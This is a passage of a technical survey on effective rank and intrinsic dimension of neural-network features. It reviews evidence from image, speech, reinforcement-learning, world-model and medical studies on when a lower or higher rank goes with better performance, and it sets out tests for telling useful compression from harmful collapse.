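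The correlations also depended strongly on the training objective. For self-supervised models, stable rank had a significant positive correlation on all six datasets, but for supervised models the sign varied. Width-adjusted RankMe had a negative correlation on every dataset for supervised models, and a positive or near-zero one for self-supervised models. The self-supervised results come from only 32 models, and several of these correlations were not significant.

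Arputharaj and colleagues judged intrinsic dimension the most reliable measure overall. In the full pool, its correlation was significant on all six datasets, and on five after they controlled for the number of parameters, but for ResNets it was significant on only two. They concluded that the reliability of every measure depends on architecture and training objective.

Mordacq and colleagues found a similar advantage for intrinsic dimension among 33 pretrained models, some of which were trained on images paired with text. Its correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.74, compared with 0.49 for RankMe. They cite a theoretical result that, if a network fits its $n$ training examples perfectly, its error scales roughly as $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of its features. Halving the error would then take about a thousand times as much data if $d=10$ and about a million times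 if $d=20$. The result leaves out constants, so two models with the same $d$ can still differ in accuracy.

### Higher output dimension and stronger compression together

The other broad comparison of 2026 found two correlations that seem to conflict. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families. Accuracy rose with the participation ratio of the final features, $d_L$. But it also rose with compression through the network, which Yadav measured as

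$$C=\log\frac{d_L}{d_1},$$

where $d_1$ is the participation ratio of the first layer. A negative $C$ means that the dimension falls. The partial correlations in the table remove the linear effect of the logarithm of the parameter count.

| Measure and images used | Correlation with accuracy | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| $d_L$, CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| $d_L$, ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| $C$, CIFAR-10 | −0.64 | −0.72 |
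| $C$, ImageNet | −0.65 | −0.71 |

Both correlations can hold because the networks start from different dimensions. Suppose one network compresses its features from 40 dimensions to 10, and a more accurate one compresses them from 200 to 20. The second has a higher output dimension but also a more negative $C$, −2.3 compared with −1.4. For both correlations to hold across many models, first-layer dimension generally has to rise faster with accuracy than last-layer dimension. The compression result may therefore depend largely on differences between first layers, such as their number of channels. Yadav controlled for parameter count but not for architecture family, width or training procedure.

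Higher output dimension does not always go with higher accuracy, even for one architecture on one dataset. Among 11 networks that Yadav trained on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio rose from 1.9 in the least accurate to 4.2 in the most accurate. The ResNet-18 among them had a ratio of 4.1 and an accuracy of 94.4%. In another experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on the same dataset had a ratio of 9.8 and an accuracy of only 86.8%.

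Yadav also reports that compression predicts the quality of features in 15 text-generating language models, with a correlation of 0.69. But Yadav measured quality by $d_L$ itself, not by accuracy on a task. Since $C$ contains $\log d_L$, $C$ and $d_L$ would tend to correlate even if neither was related to performance.

#### Why adding noise does not establish a cause

To test whether dimension affects accuracy, Yadav added random noise to the last hidden layer of three trained classifiers. The participation ratio rose and accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two changes. Yadav concludes that the relationship is causal.

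However, noise can also lower accuracy, depending on whether it moves points across the boundary between classes. Suppose two classes lie at −1 and 1 along one axis, so the participation ratio is 1. Adding independent noise of variance 1 along 100 other axes raises the ratio to 101, but a classifier that uses only the first axis still makes no mistakes. Adding the same noise along only the first axis instead leaves the ratio at 1 and lowers accuracy to 84%.

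Yadav's results show only a loose connection between the ratio and accuracy. At the highest noise level, the ResNet-18's ratio rose from 9.8 to 229, but the network lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. A DenseNet-121, whose ratio rose by 666, lost 75.7 points. The ratio also rose as accuracy fell, which is the opposite of the main finding that classifiers with a higher output dimension were more accurate.

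In a second intervention, Yadav kept only the leading principal components of the features. Keeping nine components preserved the ResNet-18's accuracy to within 0.05 points, while keeping only eight lowered it by 3 points. Nine is the number of directions that neural collapse predicts for ten classes. This is good evidence that the other directions were unnecessary for this task, but removing them did not improve accuracy, so it does not show that a lower dimension helps.

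### Following a single training run

Choosing a checkpoint from one run is a different problem from choosing between finished models. Mordacq and colleagues found that as accuracy improved during DINO training, intrinsic dimension fell and RankMe rose. The two trends are compatible, as the earlier helix example shows. But both measures changed fairly steadily, so either would correlate well with accuracy in this run, as would the number of training steps.

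For I-JEPA, by contrast, *LiDAR* reports that the effective rank rose early in training and then quickly fell, and that the best accuracy came far from the peak in rank. Selecting the checkpoint with the highest rank would therefore have given a poor model.

The best checkpoint also depends on the task. In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 self-supervised methods on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Late in training, segmentation got worse for all 16 methods, although whole-image classification generally kept improving. They evaluated how well several label-free measures ranked the checkpoints using Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of checkpoint pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly.

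| Measure | Average coefficient |
|---|---|
| RankMe on whole-image features | −0.08 |
| RankMe on features of image patches | 0.24 |
| Patch rank combined with separation between clusters | 0.57 |

The patch features lost dimensions in MoCo v3. In DINO, the classes became harder to separate, which effective rank does not measure. Even the combined measure had a coefficient close to zero for DINO on two of the four datasets.

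#### A test with known answers

Nobody knows everything an encoder ought to represent in natural images, so Kakati (October 2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, used synthetic images generated from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy. Kakati trained the encoders with a reduced version of LeJEPA, a self-supervised method that makes the outputs for two views of an image similar and pushes the distribution of outputs towards a standard normal. Kakati then used ridge regression to predict the factors from the features of new images, and called the average share of variance explained "readability".

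In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose. Kakati compared runs whose readability declined with runs whose readability did not, using 11 label-free signals. The declining runs scored better on eight of these signals, including RankMe and intrinsic dimension, at every checkpoint after the decline began.

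The checkpoint with the highest RankMe always came at or after the start of the decline. Its readability was a median of 0.21 below that of the best checkpoint, the same shortfall as from taking the last checkpoint. Automatic detection of sudden changes in the signals did little better. Even the best combination of signal and detection method, chosen after seeing the results, raised an alarm near the start of only 9 of 26 declines.

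Part of the rise in RankMe came from the uncentred mean, which was the largest direction in the spectrum and whose share fell. But the rank still rose in 11 of the 13 declining runs that Kakati checked with centring. Each encoder lost mainly one combination of the three factors, and such a loss can easily go unnoticed in a measure of overall spread.

The evidence comes from small encoders and a single image generator. The decline also disappeared when Kakati partly redrew the shape factors between the two views, so it may be uncommon in normal training. Still, it shows that effective rank can rise while an encoder loses some of what it has learned.

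### Early prediction in speech models

Effective rank worked better in speech recognition. In *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models with the same architecture, varying the batch size and the share of audio hidden during training. They measured the entropy rank of the features from all time steps in about an hour of audio.

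The rank after 50,000 steps had a correlation of −0.90 with the word error rate after 200,000 steps, so models with a higher rank tended to make fewer mistakes. The pretraining loss was a poor guide because its correlation with the error rate was only −0.30, which means that a lower loss went with slightly more mistakes. Hiding more audio makes the training task harder and raises the loss, even if the model learns more from the harder task.

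This success did not hold for every task. For recognising Basque, a language outside the pretraining data, the correlation between rank and errors was −0.89 at 50,000 steps but zero at 200,000. For verifying a speaker's identity, the correlation at 200,000 steps was 0.58, so models with higher rank tended to make more errors. The finished models performed almost equally on both tasks, which makes any ranking of them by performance unreliable.

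A small amount of labelled evaluation also predicted the final error rate slightly better than effective rank did. The word error rate after 50,000 steps, measured with a briefly trained recogniser, had a correlation of 0.95 with the final error rate. Effective rank is therefore most useful here when labels are missing.

### Why the signs differ

When a classifier is judged on the task it was trained for, the number of classes provides a natural target for the effective rank of its last layer. Neural collapse predicts one direction for two classes and two directions for three. Yadav fine-tuned eight language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The participation ratio was 4.43 in the least accurate model and 1.27 in the most accurate, and its correlation with accuracy was −0.96. Among four models fine-tuned on a three-class task, the ratio fell from 5.21 to 1.89 as accuracy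 rose. Lower values were better on both tasks, perhaps because all but the best models were well above the target.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so many more feature directions can be useful, and a higher value could mean that a network separates more classes. This might explain the positive correlation among Yadav's ImageNet classifiers, but the evidence is mixed. Arputharaj and colleagues found correlations of only 0.24 for RankMe and 0.08 for stable rank in supervised ImageNet models.

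A network that does well on its training task may transfer poorly to another, because the new task may depend on information the network has discarded, as happens in the late layers of Masarczyk and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. Self-supervised training has no labels to specify which directions to keep, and a common failure is losing too many. A high rank rules out that failure, which fits the mostly positive correlations for self-supervised models, but it does not guarantee that the directions contain anything useful.

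Some studies predict the generalisation gap instead of accuracy. Choosing a model by its gap can give a different result from choosing by accuracy, as it did with Chizat and colleagues' linearised network. If the features are too limited for the task, low rank could go with both a small gap and low accuracy.

Within one training run, the sign of the correlation between effective rank and accuracy depends on when researchers measure them. In language-model pretraining, accuracy can rise while effective rank grows or while it shrinks. A correlation across checkpoints is therefore weak evidence of which of two finished models is better.

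The choice of layer also matters. Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry in a competition to predict the generalisation gap. They used the labels to measure how tightly the features of each class clustered. On the competition's public tasks, this measure worked best in middle and deeper layers before the penultimate one. They suggest that features in the penultimate layer may look equally well organised whatever the gap. The same could apply to effective rank, since the features there end up with about one direction per class in most classifiers, even those that have memorised random labels.

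These distinctions explain many of the opposite signs, but not the sizes of the correlations. None of these studies varied the task, the use of labels, the layer and the stage of training together.

### A controlled test

Jiang and colleagues' study is the historical template for testing a measure on trained networks. Their main experiment used three values for each of seven settings, giving $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise differences in training loss alone could predict the generalisation gap.

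They then compared networks that differed in only one setting. For setting $i$, let $\psi_i$ be Kendall's coefficient between the measure and the gap within each such group, averaged over all the groups. The overall score is

$$\Psi=\frac17\sum_{i=1}^7\psi_i.$$

The correlation between effective rank and accuracy can change sign when networks of different widths are pooled. Suppose three networks of width 512 have effective ranks of 100, 120 and 140 and accuracies of 72%, 71% and 70%. Three networks of width 1,024 have effective ranks of 200, 220 and 240 and accuracies of 80%, 79% and 78%. Across all six networks, the one with the higher rank also has the higher accuracy in 9 of the 15 pairs, so Kendall's rank correlation coefficient is 0.2. Within each width it is −1. In this example, someone choosing a learning rate for a network of fixed width should prefer the one that gives the lower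 rank.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether a measure helped to predict which of two networks had the larger gap when they already knew up to two of the settings. Parameter count added no information. To show what score was realistic, they ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. This ranking had a $\Psi$ of only 0.49, so a score well below 1 can still be good.

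The following procedure adapts their approach to effective rank.

1. Decide what to predict, such as the gap, accuracy on the training task or accuracy on a new task. Also decide in advance whether a high or low value should be better.

2. Train groups of networks that differ in one setting, with at least three values and several random seeds. Keep the architecture and width fixed within each group. Stop supervised networks at the same training loss. For self-supervised networks, use the same amount of training instead, because changing the task or the loss weights makes losses hard to compare.

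3. Measure the last hidden layer and at least one middle layer. Use the same inputs, sample size, centring and formula for every network.

4. Compute the rank correlation within each group and average the results. Report the correlation over the whole pool separately. To estimate uncertainty, resample whole families of related models, as Arputharaj and colleagues did, since near-copies are not independent evidence.

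5. Compare effective rank with validation loss. For self-supervised models, use a small labelled probe. Include training loss, parameter count and width as further baselines. If validation loss is available, test whether effective rank still predicts performance among networks with similar validation losses.

6. Report the accuracy lost by following the rule. In the DINO transformer experiment, for example, following RankMe cost 5.5 points. Compare this cost with that of choosing at random and, for checkpoints, with that of taking the last one.

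7. Repeat the measurement on networks trained with shuffled labels, and after adding random coordinates that the output layer ignores. If the value barely responds to the shuffled labels or changes greatly with the ignored coordinates, it is measuring something other than useful structure.

8. Test the final rule on new models and a new dataset. Trying several layers and formulas on one set of models and keeping the best will make almost any measure look predictive.

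## Changing effective rank on purpose and recognising harmful collapse

Changing effective rank deliberately tests its effect better than correlations do, although the usual methods change other things too. A small example shows how these methods work. Take two features with variance 1 and covariance 0.8:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so the entropy rank on eigenvalues is 1.38.

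### Methods that raise the rank

Self-supervised methods often train a network to give similar features to two altered views of the same image. A network that gives every image the same features does this perfectly, so the loss needs another term to keep the features spread out. *VICReg* (2021) adds two penalties on the covariance matrix of the $d$ features. Leaving out a small constant, they are

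$$\frac1d\sum_j\max\big(0,\,1-\sqrt{C_{jj}}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1d\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2.$$

In the example, the variance penalty is 0 and the covariance penalty is 0.64. Halving the covariance to 0.4 raises the rank to 1.84, and removing it raises the rank to 2. The variance penalty blocks the model from lowering the covariance penalty by just shrinking the features. Shrinking both tenfold would divide the covariance penalty by 10,000 but leave the rank at 1.38.

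SIGReg is the term that pushes features towards a standard normal distribution in *LeJEPA* (2025). It projects them onto random unit vectors $a$ and averages

$$\int w(t)\,\big|\varphi_a(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\,dt,$$

where $\varphi_a(t)$ is the average of $e^{it\,a^\top f}$ over the feature vectors $f$ in a batch, $e^{-t^2/2}$ is its value for a standard normal distribution, and $w$ is a weighting function. In the example, each feature has variance 1 on its own, but the variance is 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1). SIGReg pushes both towards 1, which raises the rank to 2.

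With small batches, this pressure is weak. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, confined batches of 256 vectors to 48 of 64 dimensions and adjusted the vectors to minimise SIGReg. Every batch passed the normality test behind SIGReg, as did 90% of batches confined to 32 dimensions. Confining features to 48 dimensions makes their variance differ between projections, but the variance of those values is only about 0.010. Sampling noise alone contributes about 0.008 with 256 vectors and 0.002 with 1,024. The collapse therefore becomes detectable with larger batches, but not with more projections. Das and Chaudhari constructed these batches to pass the test, but they also found that the participation ratio in real LeJEPA training stayed far below the number of dimensions.

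Contrastive methods push different images apart. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, analysed the InfoNCE loss, in which $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the features of two views of image $i$:

$$-\sum_i\log\frac{e^{-\|z_i-z_i'\|^2/2}}{e^{-\|z_i-z_i'\|^2/2}+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-\|z_i-z_j\|^2/2}}.$$

The exponentials give the most weight to pairs of images with similar features, and these pairs differ least along the strong directions. In the linear model, with many images, no augmentation and Gaussian inputs of equal variance in all directions, the example's weak direction would grow about three times as fast as the strong one, each relative to its own size, so the rank would rise.

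### Methods that lower the rank

A bottleneck is a layer with only $k$ neurons. If the layers around it are linear, the features have the form $F=UV$, where $V$ has $k$ rows, so their rank is at most $k$. A nuclear-norm penalty adds $\tau\sum_i\sigma_i$ to the loss, where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $F$. When the rest of the loss is half the squared distance to some target features, the solution is the target with $\tau$ subtracted from each singular value and any negative results set to zero. Weight decay lowers the rank only when the loss gradient restores some directions and not others.

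| Change to the example | Eigenvalues | Entropy rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8, 0.2 | 1.38 |
| Covariance penalty halves the covariance | 1.4, 0.6 | 1.84 |
| SIGReg reaches its target | 1, 1 | 2 |
| One-neuron linear bottleneck keeps the leading direction | 1.8, 0 | 1 |
| Nuclear-norm penalty subtracts 0.4 from $\sqrt{1.8}$ and $\sqrt{0.2}$ | 0.89, 0.002 | 1.02 |
| Weight decay shrinks both features by 30%, with no restoring gradient | 0.88, 0.10 | 1.38 |

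### Dimensional collapse in self-supervised learning

Contrastive repulsion does not always prevent dimensional collapse. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, a contrastive method, on ImageNet, several of the 128 directions in its output had almost no variance.

One cause is strong augmentation. In a linear network with weights $W$, the InfoNCE gradient gives

$$\dot W=WX,\qquad X=\Sigma_{\text{data}}-\Sigma_{\text{aug}},$$

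where $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between images and $\Sigma_{\text{aug}}$ is one of the differences between views of the same image. Suppose the data variance is 1 in both of two directions, while the augmentation variance is 0.5 in one and 2 in the other. If $X$ stays fixed, the weights for these directions change as $e^{0.5t}$ and $e^{-t}$. Features that start with equal variance have an entropy rank of 2 at $t=0$ and 1.21 at $t=1$. This is useful compression if the second direction contains only irrelevant changes, such as lighting. It does harm if a later task depends on that direction, as when augmentation changes colours and the task is to tell flowers apart by colour.

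Collapse can also happen with weak augmentation if the network has more than one layer. Singular values then grow in proportion to their size, as in other products of matrices, so the smallest grow most slowly.

A projector helps restore the encoder's rank. Without one, the 2,048 features of SimCLR's encoder also collapsed. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe on these features.

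| Projector during training | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Trainable, linear | 61.1% |
| Fixed, low-rank, linear | 62.3% |
| Trainable, two layers, nonlinear | 66.5% |

The fixed low-rank projector was slightly better than the trainable linear one, so an encoder can have better features even when a bottleneck follows it. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear projector works. The experiment also does not show how much of the 15-point gain comes from rank, because a projector changes all the gradients that reach the encoder.

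Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) make a closer comparison in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*. They trained a small vision transformer to match views and predict hidden image patches, and averaged the results over five seeds.

| Matching loss | Regulariser | Effective rank | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | SIGReg | 9.4 | 49.2% |
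| Contrastive | SIGReg | 87.5 | 55.0% |
| Contrastive | RDMReg, which matches a different distribution | 109.8 | 55.1% |
| Contrastive | None | 167.7 | 51.6% |
| Contrastive | Variance and covariance penalties | 248.4 | 51.1% |

Accuracy was highest at intermediate ranks. With squared distance, giving SIGReg more weight raised the rank but lowered accuracy. Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that effective rank can diagnose collapse but does not measure quality. They measured rank after the projector, so the table does not show how many directions the encoder used. They also describe squared distance without a regulariser as collapsed, which is inconsistent with the effective rank of 164.5 they report for it.

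A large change in rank can also have little effect on task performance. *BRepJEPA* (2026) reports that, in a network for computer-aided design models, the projected features had an effective rank of 115 with SIGReg and 34 without it, but SIGReg improved the score on one labelling task by only 1.6 points. The ranks were much closer in the final layer of the teacher network (a second encoder that supplies the training targets), at 65 with SIGReg and 54 without it.

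### Feature rank in reinforcement learning

Networks that estimate future reward often learn by bootstrapping, where the training target is the next reward plus a discounted estimate from an earlier copy of the same network.

Kumar and colleagues found that feature rank fell as this kind of training continued, and performance usually fell with it. In Atari games learned from a fixed set of recorded play, the cumulative rank of a 512-neuron layer, with $\delta=0.01$, was often only 20 to 100. Rank still fell when they reinitialised the network before each round of fitting, but it did not collapse when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the total rewards that actually followed. In a small grid world where they could calculate the true values, a linear fit from the features to those values got worse as the rank collapsed, so the features were losing information that the task needed.

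Repeated fitting can lower rank because each round shrinks the weak directions further. Suppose the targets are the previous predictions, and each round is a kernel ridge regression with penalty 1. A direction with eigenvalue 16 keeps 94% of its size per round, and one with eigenvalue 1 keeps 50%. After five rounds, 74% of the first remains but only 3% of the second. In reinforcement learning, the targets also contain rewards, which can restore some directions.

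Kumar and colleagues then tried to raise the rank by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$0.001\,\big(\sigma_{\max}^2(F)-\sigma_{\min}^2(F)\big).$$

With recorded data, the penalty improved a standard deep Q-network (DQN) in all 16 games, by a median of 74.5%. It improved CQL, a method designed for recorded data, in 11 of 16 games, by a median of 14.1%. When agents collected new data during training, the median score rose by 20.6% for Rainbow, an extended DQN, but fell by 11.5% for DQN. The penalty changes the scale of the features, since halving the features divides the penalty by four. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the penalty treats a symptom, not the root cause.

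Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, tested the link across many more settings. Networks with higher rank scored better within a narrow range of settings, but the correlation disappeared over a broad range, where some low-rank networks scored well and some high-rank networks scored poorly. Switching from ReLU to tanh, a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity, raised the final rank by about 67. In the two games they examined closely, higher rank went with better performance when the networks used ReLU, but the relationship was mostly weak or absent with tanh.

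Dead neurons may explain this difference. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every input removes a row from the feature matrix and passes no gradient to its incoming weights, so it both lowers the rank and hinders learning. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the late collapse in their ReLU networks to large numbers of dead neurons. They also saw an earlier collapse, within a few updates, that did not hurt performance and later reversed.

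#### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning when its data or targets change. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Dohare and colleagues found in 2024 that standard deep networks trained on sequences of tasks lose all plasticity within a few million gradient steps. Low feature rank is one proposed explanation. In *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), a network trained on several Atari games lost feature rank as its performance collapsed.

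The evidence that low rank causes plasticity loss is weak. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) describes experiments designed to falsify proposed explanations, in which feature rank correlated positively or negatively with plasticity depending on the environment's reward structure. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), networks with CReLU, which outputs the positive and negative parts of each weighted sum separately, had the highest rank in every setting, even where they lost much of their plasticity. The paper calls this measure feature rank but describes it as the rank of the weight matrices, so it is less direct evidence about features.

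Raising the rank can even cause the loss of plasticity it is meant to prevent. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) argues that optimising for diverse features pushes neurons into ranges where their slope is zero for most inputs, so they pass on little gradient. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies PPO, which trains an agent's choice of actions directly, and looks at a different matrix, the loss's second derivatives. As the agent's choices become less random, the effective rank of this matrix falls to at most the batch size times the number of action dimensions. With a batch of 64 and six dimensions, that is 384, however many weights the network has. *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause of plasticity loss remains unknown.

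These results show that high rank is not enough to preserve plasticity, but very low rank can still be harmful. For example, if the last layer's features have rank 3 and stay fixed, a linear output layer cannot fit ten independent targets. Training can still recover if the earlier layers can change, so dead neurons and vanishing gradients, which can prevent that change, also matter.

### When lower rank went with better planning

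LeWM is a world model, a network that predicts how its features will change after an action so that an agent can plan. It applies SIGReg to all 192 features. *Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) improves on it by applying SIGReg separately within $K$ fixed random subspaces of $192/K$ dimensions each. The table gives the percentage of planning tasks solved, averaged over six seeds.

| Environment | LeWM | Sub-JEPA |
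|---|---|---|
| Two-Room (navigation) | 84.3 | 95.0 |
| Reacher (moving a two-joint arm) | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| OGB-Cube (3D manipulation) | 67.3 | 76.3 |

Effective rank fell in all four environments, and it fell most in the two with the largest gains. The new target allows a much lower rank because it constrains the covariance less. A full covariance matrix for 192 features has 18,528 independent entries, and the original SIGReg target fixes all of them. The new target, with 32 subspaces of six dimensions, fixes only $32\times21=672$ combinations of them.

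Zhao and colleagues changed the regulariser and chose $K$ separately for PushT, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of rank. Increasing $K$ from 16 to 32 cut the success rate on PushT from 89% to 28%, but they do not report the ranks for that comparison. Four environments are also too few to establish a relationship between the fall in rank and the gain, and the gain on Reacher is small compared with the variation between seeds.

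Another possible explanation comes from Das and Chaudhari, who argue that a full Gaussian target is too strict because it requires the length of a feature vector to be independent of its direction, whereas ambiguous images naturally get shorter vectors. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SIGReg gave 78.9% accuracy. Separate penalties on length, direction and their independence gave 80.0%, and dropping the independence penalty gave 81.0%. Even without that penalty, the target keeps every eigenvalue of the features' uncentred second-moment matrix within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1, so the effective rank stays close to the maximum. Relaxing a Gaussian target can therefore help without aiming for a lower effective rank, at least in image classification.

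Zhao and colleagues' best evidence that the compression was harmless comes from probes on PushT. The probes recovered the positions of the agent and the block at least as well from Sub-JEPA's features as from LeWM's. A linear probe recovered the block's angle slightly less well from Sub-JEPA's features (a correlation of 0.884, compared with 0.902 for LeWM), but a small nonlinear probe did equally well on both.

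### When higher rank went with better medical predictions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data*, report the opposite pattern for health records, clinical text and combinations of the two. One of their penalties is

$$\Big\|\frac{\Sigma}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}-\frac1dI\Big\|_F^2=\frac{1}{\text{participation ratio}}-\frac1d,$$

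where $\Sigma$ is the features' uncentred Gram matrix divided by the number of inputs. Minimising this penalty is exactly the same as maximising the participation ratio. In the two-feature example it is 0.32. Two other penalties reduce correlations between features and keep the leading directions stable between related observations, such as successive visits by a patient. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

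| Training | Effective rank | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.2 | 0.781 |
| Contrastive | 47.9 | 0.792 |
| Reconstruction of hidden data | 51.6 | 0.764 |
| All three penalties | 86.4 | 0.824 |
| Without the participation-ratio penalty | 52.1 | 0.781 |
| Without the correlation penalty | 58.9 | 0.794 |
| Without the stability penalty | 63.7 | 0.802 |

Among the versions with penalties, AUROC rises with rank, but each version has a different loss, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank either. Of the three standard methods, the one with the highest rank has the lowest AUROC. None of the three penalties directly requires the features to predict anything clinical, so a high rank could also come from irrelevant variation.

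*Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) found that variance and covariance penalties helped on some tasks but not others. They seemed to help most when a diagnosis could draw on several complementary kinds of structural variation. These results may differ from Sub-JEPA's because planning with a few moving objects needs far fewer directions than predicting many medical outcomes.

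### Telling useful compression from harmful collapse

Effective rank cannot show whether the remaining directions are the right ones. Suppose eight inputs cover every combination of three factors, $y$, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 or −1, and the label is $y$.

| Features | Covariance matrix | Effective rank | Best accuracy for $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(y,a)$ | Identity | 2 | 100% |
| $(a,b)$ | Identity | 2 | 50% |
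| $y$ alone | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The first two feature sets have identical spectra, so every spectral measure gives them the same value, but only the first keeps the label direction. The third has a lower rank but keeps everything this task needs. If the features were $(a,ay)$ instead, the rank would again be 2, but the best linear classifier would get 75% of the inputs right. A nonlinear classifier could get them all right by multiplying the two features.

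The most direct check is therefore to test whether a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe can recover the needed information on held-out inputs. Repeating the test at earlier checkpoints shows whether the network lost the information or never learned it. If only the linear probe gets worse, the features may still contain the information in a nonlinear form.

Probes for the original task don't measure information that is useful only for a later task, so transfer has to be tested separately. Testing plasticity requires further training, because a probe on frozen features cannot detect its loss. One can train the network and a freshly initialised copy on a new task, using the same data, optimiser and number of steps for both. If the old network learns more slowly or ends with a higher training loss, it has probably lost plasticity.

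The number of directions the task requires gives a rough lower limit on effective rank. With numerical targets and a linear output layer, the task requires one direction per independent target. With $C$ classes, neural collapse uses $C-1$ directions, but arranging the classes in a circle takes only two, so a rank below $C-1$ is a warning sign, not proof of harm.

It also helps to measure effective rank at several layers. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) shows features that collapse after the projector but not before it. This collapse may do no harm if users discard the projector.

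| Observation | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Rank falls, while probes, transfer and further training hold up | Useful or harmless compression |
| Rank falls and probes get worse in the final layer only | The final layer has specialised, so an earlier one may transfer better |
| Rank falls and probes get worse in every layer | Harmful collapse |
| Probes hold up, but the network learns new tasks more slowly than a fresh one | Loss of plasticity; check for dead neurons and small gradients |
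| Rank rises while probes get worse | The network is losing needed information despite spreading its features more widely |

When the tests suggest that the collapse is harmful, training several networks with increasing weight on a rank-raising penalty can help to find the cause. Each weight needs several seeds, and each run should record rank, probe results, feature scale and the number of dead neurons. If performance improves only when dead neurons recover, a method that revives them without targeting rank should work about as well. If two penalties produce the same rank but different performance, something other than rank must account for the difference.
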